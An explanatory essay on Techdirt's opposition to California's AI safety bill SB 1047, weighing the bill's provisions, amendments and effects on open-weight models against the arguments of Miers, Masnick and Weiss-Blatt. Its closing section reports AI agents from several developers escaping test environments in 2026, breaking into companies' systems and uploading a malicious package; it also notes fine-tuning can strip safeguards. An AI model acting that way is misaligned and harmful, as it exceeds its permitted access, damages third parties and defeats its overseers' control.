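# Techdirt's opposition to California's SB 1047 and its case for open-source AI

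## What was SB 1047, and what did Techdirt publish about it?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Techdirt, a long-running website on technology policy, opposed the bill. The site is known to have published only three articles about it that year, by three people who did not all make the same case. Only one article went through the bill's provisions, and it was written by Jess Miers, a visiting law professor, rather than by Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick.

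### Techdirt and its founder

Masnick started the site in 1997, by Techdirt's own account, and it grew from one man's blog into a group effort. It first covered how law and policy affect companies' ability to innovate, and later added civil liberties and consumer rights. Roush (2023), in *Masnick's Techdirt has been chronicling since 1998*, relays a New York Times profile reporting that Techdirt has a handful of employees and paid contributors and found nearly all of them in its comments section. Despite its size, it has sometimes had wide reach. *Mike Masnick*, a short biography from Columbia World Projects, cites a Harvard study that found Techdirt was the most linked-to media source in the debate over SOPA, a federal copyright bill that collapsed in 2012. Masnick also runs a think tank, the Copia Institute, and coined the term "Streisand effect" for attempts to suppress speech that end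 up publicizing it.

Techdirt's most persistent cause is Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law. In *Eric Goldman's Techdirt Profile*, the law professor Eric Goldman summarizes it as saying that websites aren't liable for third-party content. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. Techdirt maintains that many complaints about Section 230 are really complaints about the First Amendment, which would protect most of the disputed speech anyway. It also argues that repeal would mainly make the same legal outcomes slower and more expensive to reach. Masnick has also long argued that nobody can moderate content well at the scale of a large platform.

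These positions rest on the view that people who misuse a general-purpose tool should answer for the misuse, and that shifting the blame to the toolmaker makes toolmakers too cautious, which harms everyone else. SB 1047 would have shifted some responsibility to the makers of AI models, so regular readers could have expected Techdirt to oppose it.

### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, is the usual measure of how much work this takes.

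Many leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, as Meta did with its Llama 2 model in 2023. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. People in the SB 1047 debate mostly called them "open source", although their developers may withhold the training data and code.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to adapt it to a task, and it usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Techdirt's *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation*, by Miers, gives the example of BERT, a Google language model that many companies have fine-tuned to detect sentiment in text or answer questions. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for this and cut a customer off, but one that has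 published its weights can't do either, and it can't recall the copies. Any rule holding developers responsible for later versions of their models therefore matters most to those who release weights openly.

### The bill as the legislature passed it

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Miers cites an estimate of around 10^23 operations for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which is a thousandth of the threshold, and notes that GPT-4 also fell short of it. The bill covered any company doing business in California if its model was large enough, wherever the company was based.

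Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model, and taken on a developer's duties for it, if the work cost more than $10 million and passed a compute threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a blogger's explanation of the August text, gives that threshold as 3×10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned below either threshold would have been a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy. The original developer's duties would have extended to derivatives.

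The disasters in view went by the name "critical harm", and the bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone to create or use;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
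- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

An exclusion narrowed the list. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would protect the model from theft, which tests it would run for critical harms, and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy, give the state Attorney General a fuller one on request, and keep the unredacted version for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In the final text, the shutdown requirement covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy on a stranger's computer.

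Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. Reasonable care is a legal standard that requires the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances, but not certainty. After that, the developer had to review its protocol every year and, from January 1, 2026, undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. The bill also included whistleblower protection for employees who reported safety problems. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of their biggest customers.

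The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. On Mowshowitz's reading, the state could fine a developer only if its failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. For other breaches, he thought the state could seek only an injunction, a court order to comply. The penalty clause was somewhat broader than that, since it also covered violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under the bill's basic design, a developer wrote its own plan, and the state could act if the plan was missing, ignored or plainly inadequate.

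Under SB 1047, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules ("frontier" meaning the most capable models of their time). CalCompute, a public computing cluster associated with the University of California, would have served startups and researchers.

People disagreed completely about how burdensome the bill was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found descriptions that ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian". Mowshowitz, who favored the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair summary of the protocol, but it omits the duty of reasonable care, which would have let the state challenge a developer's policy even if the developer had followed it faithfully.

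### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, after a placeholder bill the previous September. The Senate passed it on May 21, 32–1. In August, Wiener amended it substantially in response to industry criticism. The Assembly approved the new text on August 28, 48–16, and the Senate, which had to vote again because of the changes, approved it on August 29, 30–9. The milder version drew eight more "no" votes in the Senate than the stricter one, which suggests how contentious the bill had become over the summer. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the legislature did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline.

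Supporters of SB 1047 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson broke with his former employer, OpenAI, to back the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*. Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* mentions an open letter of support from more than 100 current and former staff of the big AI companies. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. So did academics such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

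### The three Techdirt articles

Miers's article came first. *Jess Miers's Techdirt Profile* dates it to September 19, 2024, three weeks after the last legislative vote and ten days before the veto. By then nobody could change the text, and the article's one practical aim, stated in its closing lines, was to get Newsom to veto the bill. It is the only one of the three that goes through the bill's provisions. Miers argues that they would burden fine-tuning, expose original developers to liability for other people's changes, and favor the largest companies.

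Miers was then a visiting assistant professor at the University of Akron School of Law and already a familiar name on the site. Her November 2, 2020 piece on *jmiers230's Techdirt Profile* defends Section 230, and the 2024 article compares liability for modified AI models with liability for what users post on platforms. Before Akron she was senior counsel at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, where she helped build and lead its AI initiative, according to Stanford Law School's *Jess Miers*. The association campaigned against the bill, and its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called it "a disastrous step backwards". The author's note under the Techdirt article lists only the university post, and one reader complained in the comments that Miers was still in "Lobbyist Mode". Readers would want to know about her past job, particularly if they take the article for the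 site's own independent analysis, though it doesn't make her arguments wrong.

Masnick's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* is a short, irritable reaction published within days of the veto on Sunday, September 29. He calls the bill "pretty terrible", criticizes part of Newsom's explanation, attributes the push for regulation to a moral panic about technology, and predicts a new version the next year. In his only sentence on open source, he says some of the bill's critics had legitimate concerns that it could stifle open-source AI and lock in a few giants. He does not develop the point or cite a clause of the bill. He also says that some opponents "went a little overboard" about how terrible it would be, and that a few supporters had legitimate interests. He shared Miers's conclusion, but the post does not adopt her clause-by-clause case, so her claims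 can't be attributed to him.

In the same post, Masnick explains why Techdirt had published so little about the bill before then. He writes that Techdirt "only wrote about 1047 once", apparently referring to Miers's article. He says there were a few reasons for this but gives only one, which is that Newsom had been signaling for months that he would veto the bill, so "why waste the energy?" This explanation came after the fact and is slightly at odds with Miers's article. On September 19, she thought Newsom seemed skeptical but had not made clear what he would do, and she treated the outcome as open.

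The third piece is *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter named "AI Panic". *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile* dates it to December 30, 2024. A sequel to her *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, it covers the funding, rhetoric and policy proposals of the movement that warns of human extinction from AI. SB 1047 appears in one short passage, as the second of two "cautionary tales" after the European Union's AI Act. Weiss-Blatt writes that groups backed by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk as a major cause, supported a bill with strict liability provisions, and that academics and startup founders were caught off guard and formed a coalition against it before the veto. She uses the bill to illustrate her account of the year and does not analyze its text.

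Techdirt did not follow SB 1047 amendment by amendment or give it anything like the running coverage that made the site so prominent in the SOPA fight. Yet the bill was drawing national attention by September, when Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment about the debate it had set off. None of the three articles describes how the August text differed from the version the Senate had passed in May. Masnick does not seem to have filled this gap elsewhere. A search found no 2024 episodes about the bill on the Techdirt podcast or on Ctrl-Alt-Speech, the podcast on online speech that he co-hosts. His social media posts from that year, which the search did not cover, may contain more.

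## Would the bill have harmed open-source developers and small companies?

SB 1047 would have put no duties on a small company that adapted someone else's model. Any harm to such companies would have come through the large labs that supply the models, which is how Miers argues the bill would have hurt them.

### Miers's argument and Masnick's

Miers's Techdirt article starts with liability. The developer of a covered model would have been liable for harm done with versions that strangers had fine-tuned, and would have had to monitor those versions indefinitely. To protect itself, it could restrict modification or stop releasing weights. She expects companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI to become "hesitant to allow any modifications", and investors to see open models as a legal risk. Startups that adapt the big labs' models for chatbots or customer service would then lose the models they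 build on, leaving the market to the few companies able to train a covered model themselves.

She also argues that "reasonable care" is so vague that developers would litigate endlessly over whether they had done enough. She says audits and reporting would discourage honest red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, because every discovery might create legal trouble. She predicts that smaller firms would cross the bill's thresholds within five to ten years as hardware improved. She also argues that code is speech, so restrictions on releasing models might violate the First Amendment.

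In his Techdirt post on the veto, Masnick only called the open-source worry legitimate. He didn't name the critics he thought had exaggerated the harm, and nothing in the post suggests that Miers was one of them.

### Two terms from older drafts

Part of Miers's summary was already out of date when she wrote it. She says developers must first decide whether they can make a "positive safety determination", and she calls the term "hazardous capabilities" vague. Both terms come from the version Wiener introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the listed disasters, even if it emerged only after outside experts had modified the model. To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model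 had such a capability or came close to having one.

The California Legislature's text of April 16 replaced the first term with an optional "limited duty exemption", which an Assembly committee proposed dropping in June. The term "hazardous capability" was still in the bill on June 5. Neither term appears in the final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which refers to critical harm instead.

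Other parts of Miers's summary, such as the reasonable-care standard, do match the final text, so she seems to have mixed versions. The Chamber of Progress had cited an earlier analysis of hers in its campaign against the bill, and some passages may be left over from that period. The difference matters because ruling out a possibility before training begins is a much harder test than taking reasonable care, and a reader of her article would think the bill demanded both.

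### What the amendments changed for open models

The most important changes for open-weight developers concerned fine-tuning and shutdown.

| Text | Models covered | When a fine-tuned copy stopped being a derivative | Shutdown duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Never | All copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession" |
| June 5 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 25% of the original training compute | Did not reach models shared under a standard open license |
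| June 18 committee proposal | Same | At 3×10^25 operations | Limited to derivatives the developer controlled |
| Final, August | Same | At 3×10^25 operations, if the cost also exceeded $10 million | Limited to models and derivatives the developer controlled |

Under the February text, a modified copy remained a derivative however much training someone else had added, so a lab might have had to answer for a model that another company had largely rebuilt. Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, a copy stopped being a derivative once the added training reached a quarter of the original compute. The committee then replaced that fraction with a fixed number of operations, and the $10 million floor came last. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) gave only the compute figure when it summarized the bill in July.

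The floor helped people who fine-tuned models, since a cheap modification could not make them regulated developers. It did not help the lab that had released the original model. On the usual reading of the bill, that lab remained responsible for any modification below the floor.

Open-source developers had worried that only closed models could meet the early version of the shutdown clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains the June exception as a response to that concern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then assured the open-source community in its analysis that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch", which the final wording confirms.

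In August, Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the penalty of perjury and abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division. Earlier drafts required a senior officer to certify compliance to this new state office every year under penalty of perjury, and let the office charge fees. Mowshowitz credits the AI company Anthropic with many of the August changes. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill from the start, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the division had effectively survived, because the Board of Frontier Models had inherited most of its important functions and the board's guidance would turn into rules. The final text only required developers to "consider" the guidance, but Ball's worry had some basis, because a court judging whether a developer had been careful might well have asked why it ignored official advice.

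### BERT and the thresholds

Google's BERT was far below SB 1047's compute threshold, though Miers calls it "a covered model under SB 1047". GPT-3, her other example of a model that many companies have adapted, wasn't covered either, since by her own figures it used about a thousandth of the threshold. BERT is two years older than GPT-3 and has roughly one five-hundredth as many parameters. The Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to be covered. The derivative models Miers describes as fueling the current marketplace were therefore outside the bill, and her warning can only apply to models that nobody had yet released.

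Her prediction about small firms has a similar problem. The bill covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so falling prices would have taken models out of its scope. Suppose a training run of 2×10^26 operations costs $150 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $75 million and the bill no longer applies. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the dollar threshold, which rose with inflation. A startup that raised enough money to spend $100 million on one training run would have been covered, but that isn't a small developer in the ordinary sense.

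Miers would have had a good point against the February text. That version set no minimum training cost, and it also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As computing got cheaper and methods improved, the bill would have covered more and more firms.

### A worked example

A lab that spent $150 million and 2×10^26 operations on a model and published the weights would owe the full set of duties as the developer of a covered model. It would have to write a safety and security protocol explaining how its tests deal with modifications made after training, test the model before release, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

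A startup that then fine-tunes the model for $50,000 has no duties under the bill. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favors the bill, states that someone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning "is not a developer and has no obligations". Miers's claim that the bill forced developers of derivative models to repeat safety assessments with every update is wrong for this startup and for nearly every small company.

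Another firm, perhaps a year or two later when computing is cheaper, spends $12 million and 4×10^25 operations on fine-tuning. That passes both thresholds, so the firm has created a new covered model and takes on a developer's duties. Mowshowitz concludes that the new model is then the firm's responsibility rather than the lab's, which is broadly right. But the lab's own protocol had to address the chance that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model, and the Attorney General could still have argued that a careless release had materially enabled the harm.

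Suppose someone uses the startup's version to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. The startup has broken no duty under the bill, although victims could sue it under ordinary law. The Attorney General could sue the lab, but would have to show that it had violated the bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and that its release had caused or materially enabled the harm. The court would consider the quality of the lab's protocol, whether the lab followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the lab had investigated the risks.

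If the lab lost, it could face a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of its training compute ($15 million here) for a first violation and up to 30 percent ($45 million) for a later one. Damages could far exceed the penalty.

Read literally, the California Legislature's final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. The startup's $50,000 version would then be neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the startup had combined it with other software, which would also have made it a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake. Mowshowitz, who read the whole bill, assigns cheap fine-tunes to the original developer, and the rest of the bill makes more sense that way. The lab's lawyers would surely have raised the point, but it might not have helped them much, because the state could still argue that the original model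 had materially enabled the attack.

### How much of the argument holds

The example supports a weaker version of Miers's first step. The original developer would have been liable for other people's modifications only if it had been careless and its release had made a real contribution to a disaster. Supporters added that this was hardly new, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that negligence law already holds people liable for foreseeable harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Miers objects that liability for third parties' changes contradicts the principles that protect online platforms. But Section 230, which protects those platforms, is a special rule that Congress wrote for other people's content online, and it doesn't follow that the maker of a model should get the same protection.

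Still, saying that the law already applies understates what SB 1047 would have added. The bill would have given the Attorney General a clear right to sue, created fines tied to training costs, and required documents that could become evidence. It would also have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users in exchange for access. That provision matters a good deal for open source, where licenses routinely disclaim responsibility for what users do. Ball considers such waivers a key part of open-source software's success. Under SB 1047, the lab in the example could not have used its license to pass this liability to the startup.

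Nobody can know whether the bill would have stopped labs from releasing weights, because it never took effect. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, warned that it might unintentionally suppress open releases. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, a company best known for an image generator, so he had relevant knowledge but also an interest in the outcome. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a supporter's reply to an earlier draft, says that most open models are derivatives with no requirements of their own, so if a company built on Meta's Llama, Meta would be responsible for safety. This is a good answer to the worry that startups would be regulated, but it doesn't address Miers's fear that Meta, bearing all the responsibility, would decide not to publish its models.

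If Meta did hold back, startups would lose access to future top-end open-weight models. That would be a real loss, especially for researchers and companies that need to run models themselves, but well short of the collapse Miers describes. Startups would keep every model already released and any new one that cost less than $100 million to train, and they could still pay to fine-tune a model on its owner's servers.

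The winners would also be a narrower group than "the largest companies". Firms that sell access to closed models would gain if free competitors disappeared, while Meta, one of the largest companies, would lose. The Chamber of Progress's version of this argument doesn't fit well with Miers's either. The trade group complained that the bill favored derivative models, which it said large companies preferred, whereas Miers sees derivatives as the startups' livelihood.

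### Vague standards and candid testing

Miers is partly right about reasonable care. The standard is among the most familiar in law, and it was looser than the "reasonable assurance" it replaced. But it was much less clear what it would have required of an AI developer, because the field had few settled safety practices to compare against. For example, critical harm included disasters that followed from a model's "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, and Ball thought users could trick nearly any model of the time into providing some, depending on what "precise" meant. He feared that juries would hold developers of open models liable whenever something went wrong, however careful they had been. The four factors listed in the bill weighed against that outcome, but none of them was conclusive.

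Her point about red teaming is weaker. A developer that avoided finding problems would have violated the duty to test, and the rigor of its investigation was one of the four factors. It also would not have had to publish everything it found. It could redact trade secrets and anything that endangered public safety, and the unredacted protocols and audit reports were exempt from public-records requests. The bill did discourage candor somewhat, though. A developer had to assess in its yearly statement the risk that its protocol might be insufficient. Ball expected that developers of open models would in effect have to write that their models were less secure than closed ones, and that others would use the admission against them.

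### Is publishing a model protected speech?

Miers relies on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish encryption code, but export rules required him to get a government license first. The trial court and a panel of the federal appeals court ruled for him on the ground that source code is a form of speech. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than Miers's summary suggests.

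The Bernstein case also differed because Bernstein needed permission to publish, while SB 1047 required no license. And programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, which nobody does with a file containing billions of weights. Miers doesn't explain why protection for source code should extend to weights. The argument has some merit, because the bill did forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to block publication. Judges would have had to take a First Amendment challenge to such an order seriously. Miers shows that a lawsuit was likely but doesn't show that the state would have lost it.

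### Weights that nobody can recall

A lab cannot recall published weights or reliably stop other people from removing the safeguards. Even after amendments, the final bill required labs to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives of their models from causing critical harm. It also required reasonable protections against "unsafe post-training modifications" of the covered model, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and retrain it.

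The Assembly committee supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but it recognized this difficulty. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model processes. OpenAI also reported that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training data. The original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the minimum compute for a covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. The bill still required reasonable assurance when the committee wrote this. The August change to reasonable care softened that requirement, but developers would still have been responsible for far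 more fine-tuning than it takes to change a model's behavior.

The bill protected small fine-tuners by leaving responsibility with the lab. The committee's remedy, letting regulators adjust the compute threshold from 2027, couldn't have solved the problem. Relieving the lab would have required a threshold low enough to turn startups into regulated developers, but the $10 million floor ruled that out, and regulators couldn't change it.

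Supporters can answer that reasonable care never requires the impossible. A lab can't control an open model after release, but it can test beforehand what the model can do without its safeguards. If the model couldn't materially help cause a catastrophe even then, the lab could release it with little to fear from the bill. If it could, keeping the weights private might be the only reasonable precaution left, and SB 1047 would have effectively banned releasing that model openly. Mowshowitz would not see this as a defect, since he thinks open models can be dangerous partly because they can't be recalled. Ball thought the bill left open models in "a kind of purgatory". He also pointed out that safeguards against other people's fine-tuning might make a model perform worse, and that the bill didn't specify how much performance a developer had to give up. How much open development the bill would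 have prevented depends mainly on how soon models become capable of critical harm.

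## Was the bill built on speculative dangers?

Masnick thought the dangers behind SB 1047 were largely imaginary. In his Techdirt post on the veto, he wrote that the bill treated "fairy tales and moral panics" as legitimate concerns about what AI tools could do. He also accused its drafters of assuming there was "some way to bureaucrat your way out of bad results", a criticism that could hold even if the dangers were real.

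### Masnick's four steps

Masnick doesn't say which dangers he regards as fairy tales, and he discusses none of the harms listed in the bill. He explains instead why people wanted to regulate. After months of watching the debate, he concluded that many of them reasoned as follows:

1. Social media is bad.
2. Lawmakers missed their chance to regulate it.
3. They don't want to let that happen again with AI.
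4. They therefore need to overcorrect and regulate AI aggressively.

He calls all four points "problematic and wrong" but gives no separate reason for rejecting any of them. Regular readers could draw on his years of writing about online speech to argue against the first two, but the post contains no such arguments. The third is hard to fault on its own, because it is sensible to avoid repeating a mistake if one was made. The fourth is worded in a way no supporter of the bill would have accepted, because it describes their aim as overcorrection.

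Masnick's general explanation is that the country is in a moral panic about technology, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger. He writes that other things are going badly wrong in society and are hard to fix, so people blame what is new. This may well be true of some supporters. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who backed the bill, quotes Dean Ball's observation that some of the actors who endorsed SB 1047 dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. But calling alarm disproportionate requires an estimate of the danger, and Masnick doesn't offer one. Even if he is right that people blame new technology for problems with other causes, AI could still be dangerous for reasons that have nothing to do with social media.

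His argument is stronger when he agrees with Newsom that rules for such a new technology must be adaptable, and adds that fear of the unknown is a terrible basis for them. That would be a reasonable point even if some of the danger were real. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the criticism more carefully. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a From the New World post opposing the bill, quotes her as finding "little evidentiary basis" for it. She was judging the evidence available in 2024, and later evidence could change the answer.

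### Weiss-Blatt on the movement behind the bill

In her Techdirt recap of 2024, Weiss-Blatt gives the names and sums that Masnick leaves out. She describes the campaign against extinction risk as a top-down movement funded mainly by three billionaires associated with effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts the total at $1.6 billion and the number of organizations in the hundreds. According to a footnote, the total includes one cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, converted into $665 million, so it is a poor measure of what the movement spent on influencing laws.

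The Center for AI Safety, one of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, connects this movement to the bill. Weiss-Blatt reports that its head, Dan Hendrycks, put the probability of doom at 80 percent and then worked with Wiener on the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, the other two co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the public computing cluster and had no particular interest in extinction risk.

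Weiss-Blatt sees a pattern in which "doomers" frighten people, the fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened regret it. As evidence of regret, she cites the EU AI Act's lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, who said the law's regulatory bar may be too high. SB 1047 doesn't complete the pattern because it never took effect, so nobody had results to regret. She concludes that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down" in 2024, citing the incoming Trump administration's priorities and a House task force that found limited evidence for restricting open models.

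### Did the Center for AI Safety propose banning Llama 2?

Weiss-Blatt also lists proposals that she says would have banned AI models already in use. The proposals differed a good deal from one another and from SB 1047.

| Proposal | Threshold in operations | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 | Put requirements on "powerful AI systems"; Weiss-Blatt calls this a ban on open models |
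| International Center for Future Generations | 10^25 | Prohibited releasing advanced models openly |
| Future of Life Institute | 10^25 | Imposed "stringent regulation", in Weiss-Blatt's words |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26, plus $100 million in cost | Required a safety protocol, testing and reasonable care, with no license and no general ban on open release |

The first is the most striking, because Meta trained Llama 2 with more than 10^23 operations. Weiss-Blatt has the number right. It comes from comments the center sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, which are quoted in an essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn that Ben's Bites (2024) carried. The center suggested defining a powerful AI system as one that passed any of several thresholds, such as 10^23 operations, 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70 percent on MMLU,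 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

1a3orn infers the ban from the center's requirements, writing that they "would effectively ban open-sourcing" such systems, but doesn't quote them. Weiss-Blatt's sentence about Llama 2 is almost identical to 1a3orn's, but she writes that the center "proposed to ban" the models.

The Center for AI Safety described its position differently at the time. In *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, it supported licensing for frontier models and said open-source developers "would likely be unaffected", because current proposals covered only a handful of systems like GPT-4. That claim is hard to reconcile with a threshold that, by the center's own estimate, GPT-3 had reached. The newsletter also suggests that companies might have to secure a frontier model against theft before training it, which would make little sense if they planned to release the weights. 1a3orn's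 inference is therefore plausible, but Weiss-Blatt presents it as the center's stated policy.

SB 1047's compute threshold was a thousand times higher, and Llama 2 was far below it. A critic could still suspect that a sponsor with this history would seek stricter rules later. Aaronson considers this "stalking horse" theory the only version of the tech leaders' opposition that makes sense to him, but replies that it would count equally against any AI regulation. The bill also limited what regulators could do alone, since only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold.

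### Replies to the charge

Miers's Techdirt article opposes the bill over liability, vague standards and the effect on startups, and her argument doesn't depend on dismissing catastrophic risk. She objects that developers can't rule out every unforeseen hazard, but she never calls the hazards fanciful, and she accepts "a real risk that third-party modifications could lead to abuse" of the kind the bill anticipated. A reader could accept either her case or Masnick's doubts about the danger without accepting the other.

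The most direct reply to Masnick is the bill's list of critical harms, which includes mass casualties from weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. None of these requires a conscious machine or the end of humanity. Aaronson says people needn't be "doomers" to support SB 1047, and thinks a real doomer might find it almost irrelevant. He thinks the bill would matter most if the dangers grew gradually enough for governments to respond. His example is programmers who use AI to write code for dams or power stations, where a flaw could cause a fairly ordinary disaster.

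Aaronson also argues that anyone who finds the idea of serious harm from current AI ridiculous should not object to liability for it, since the liability would hardly ever matter. This argument is clever but incomplete, because developers would have had to write protocols, run tests and pay auditors whether or not a disaster ever happened. Neil, a commenter on Aaronson's post, adds that companies would copy one another's safety plans, because the best defense in court is to have done what everyone else did. If the shared plan had a flaw, they would all fail in the same way. Neil's objection supports Masnick's remark about bureaucracy, which Masnick did not back with an argument.

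Uncertainty about a danger can be a reason to test for it. In its report on open-weight models, NTIA recommended independent or government audits of certain closed models because it considered the best closed models' current abilities a good indication of what open models will later be able to do. By this logic, regulators don't need proof of catastrophe before they ask developers to look for warning signs. This reasoning supports the testing parts of SB 1047 much better than the liability parts.

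Weiss-Blatt's evidence about money is a reason to check the movement's claims carefully, but it can't show that they are false. The same scrutiny applies to the bill's opponents. Astral Codex Ten points out that Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism members of Congress cited, had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. It also says that Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in AI company equity after opponents accused him of a conflict of interest. The blog cites a poll, worded with the agreement of both sides, in which Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25. This suggests that the cause had some popular support, although voters are not experts on what AI can do.

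Ball opposed the bill but explained what would change his mind. In Hyperdimensional in August 2024, he wrote that models might become too dangerous to release openly, and that a large company might release them anyway. In such a world, something like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" to reduce the harm. But he wrote that this was "manifestly not the world we live in today", and he didn't know whether it would arrive in a month, in ten years or at all.

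### The break-ins of 2026

Less than two years later, AI models broke into real companies. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* that two autonomous OpenAI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had got into three companies' systems. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that both developers said the break-ins happened during testing.

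Anthropic had raised its count to four incidents by September 9. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

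These incidents followed a jump in AI models' hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

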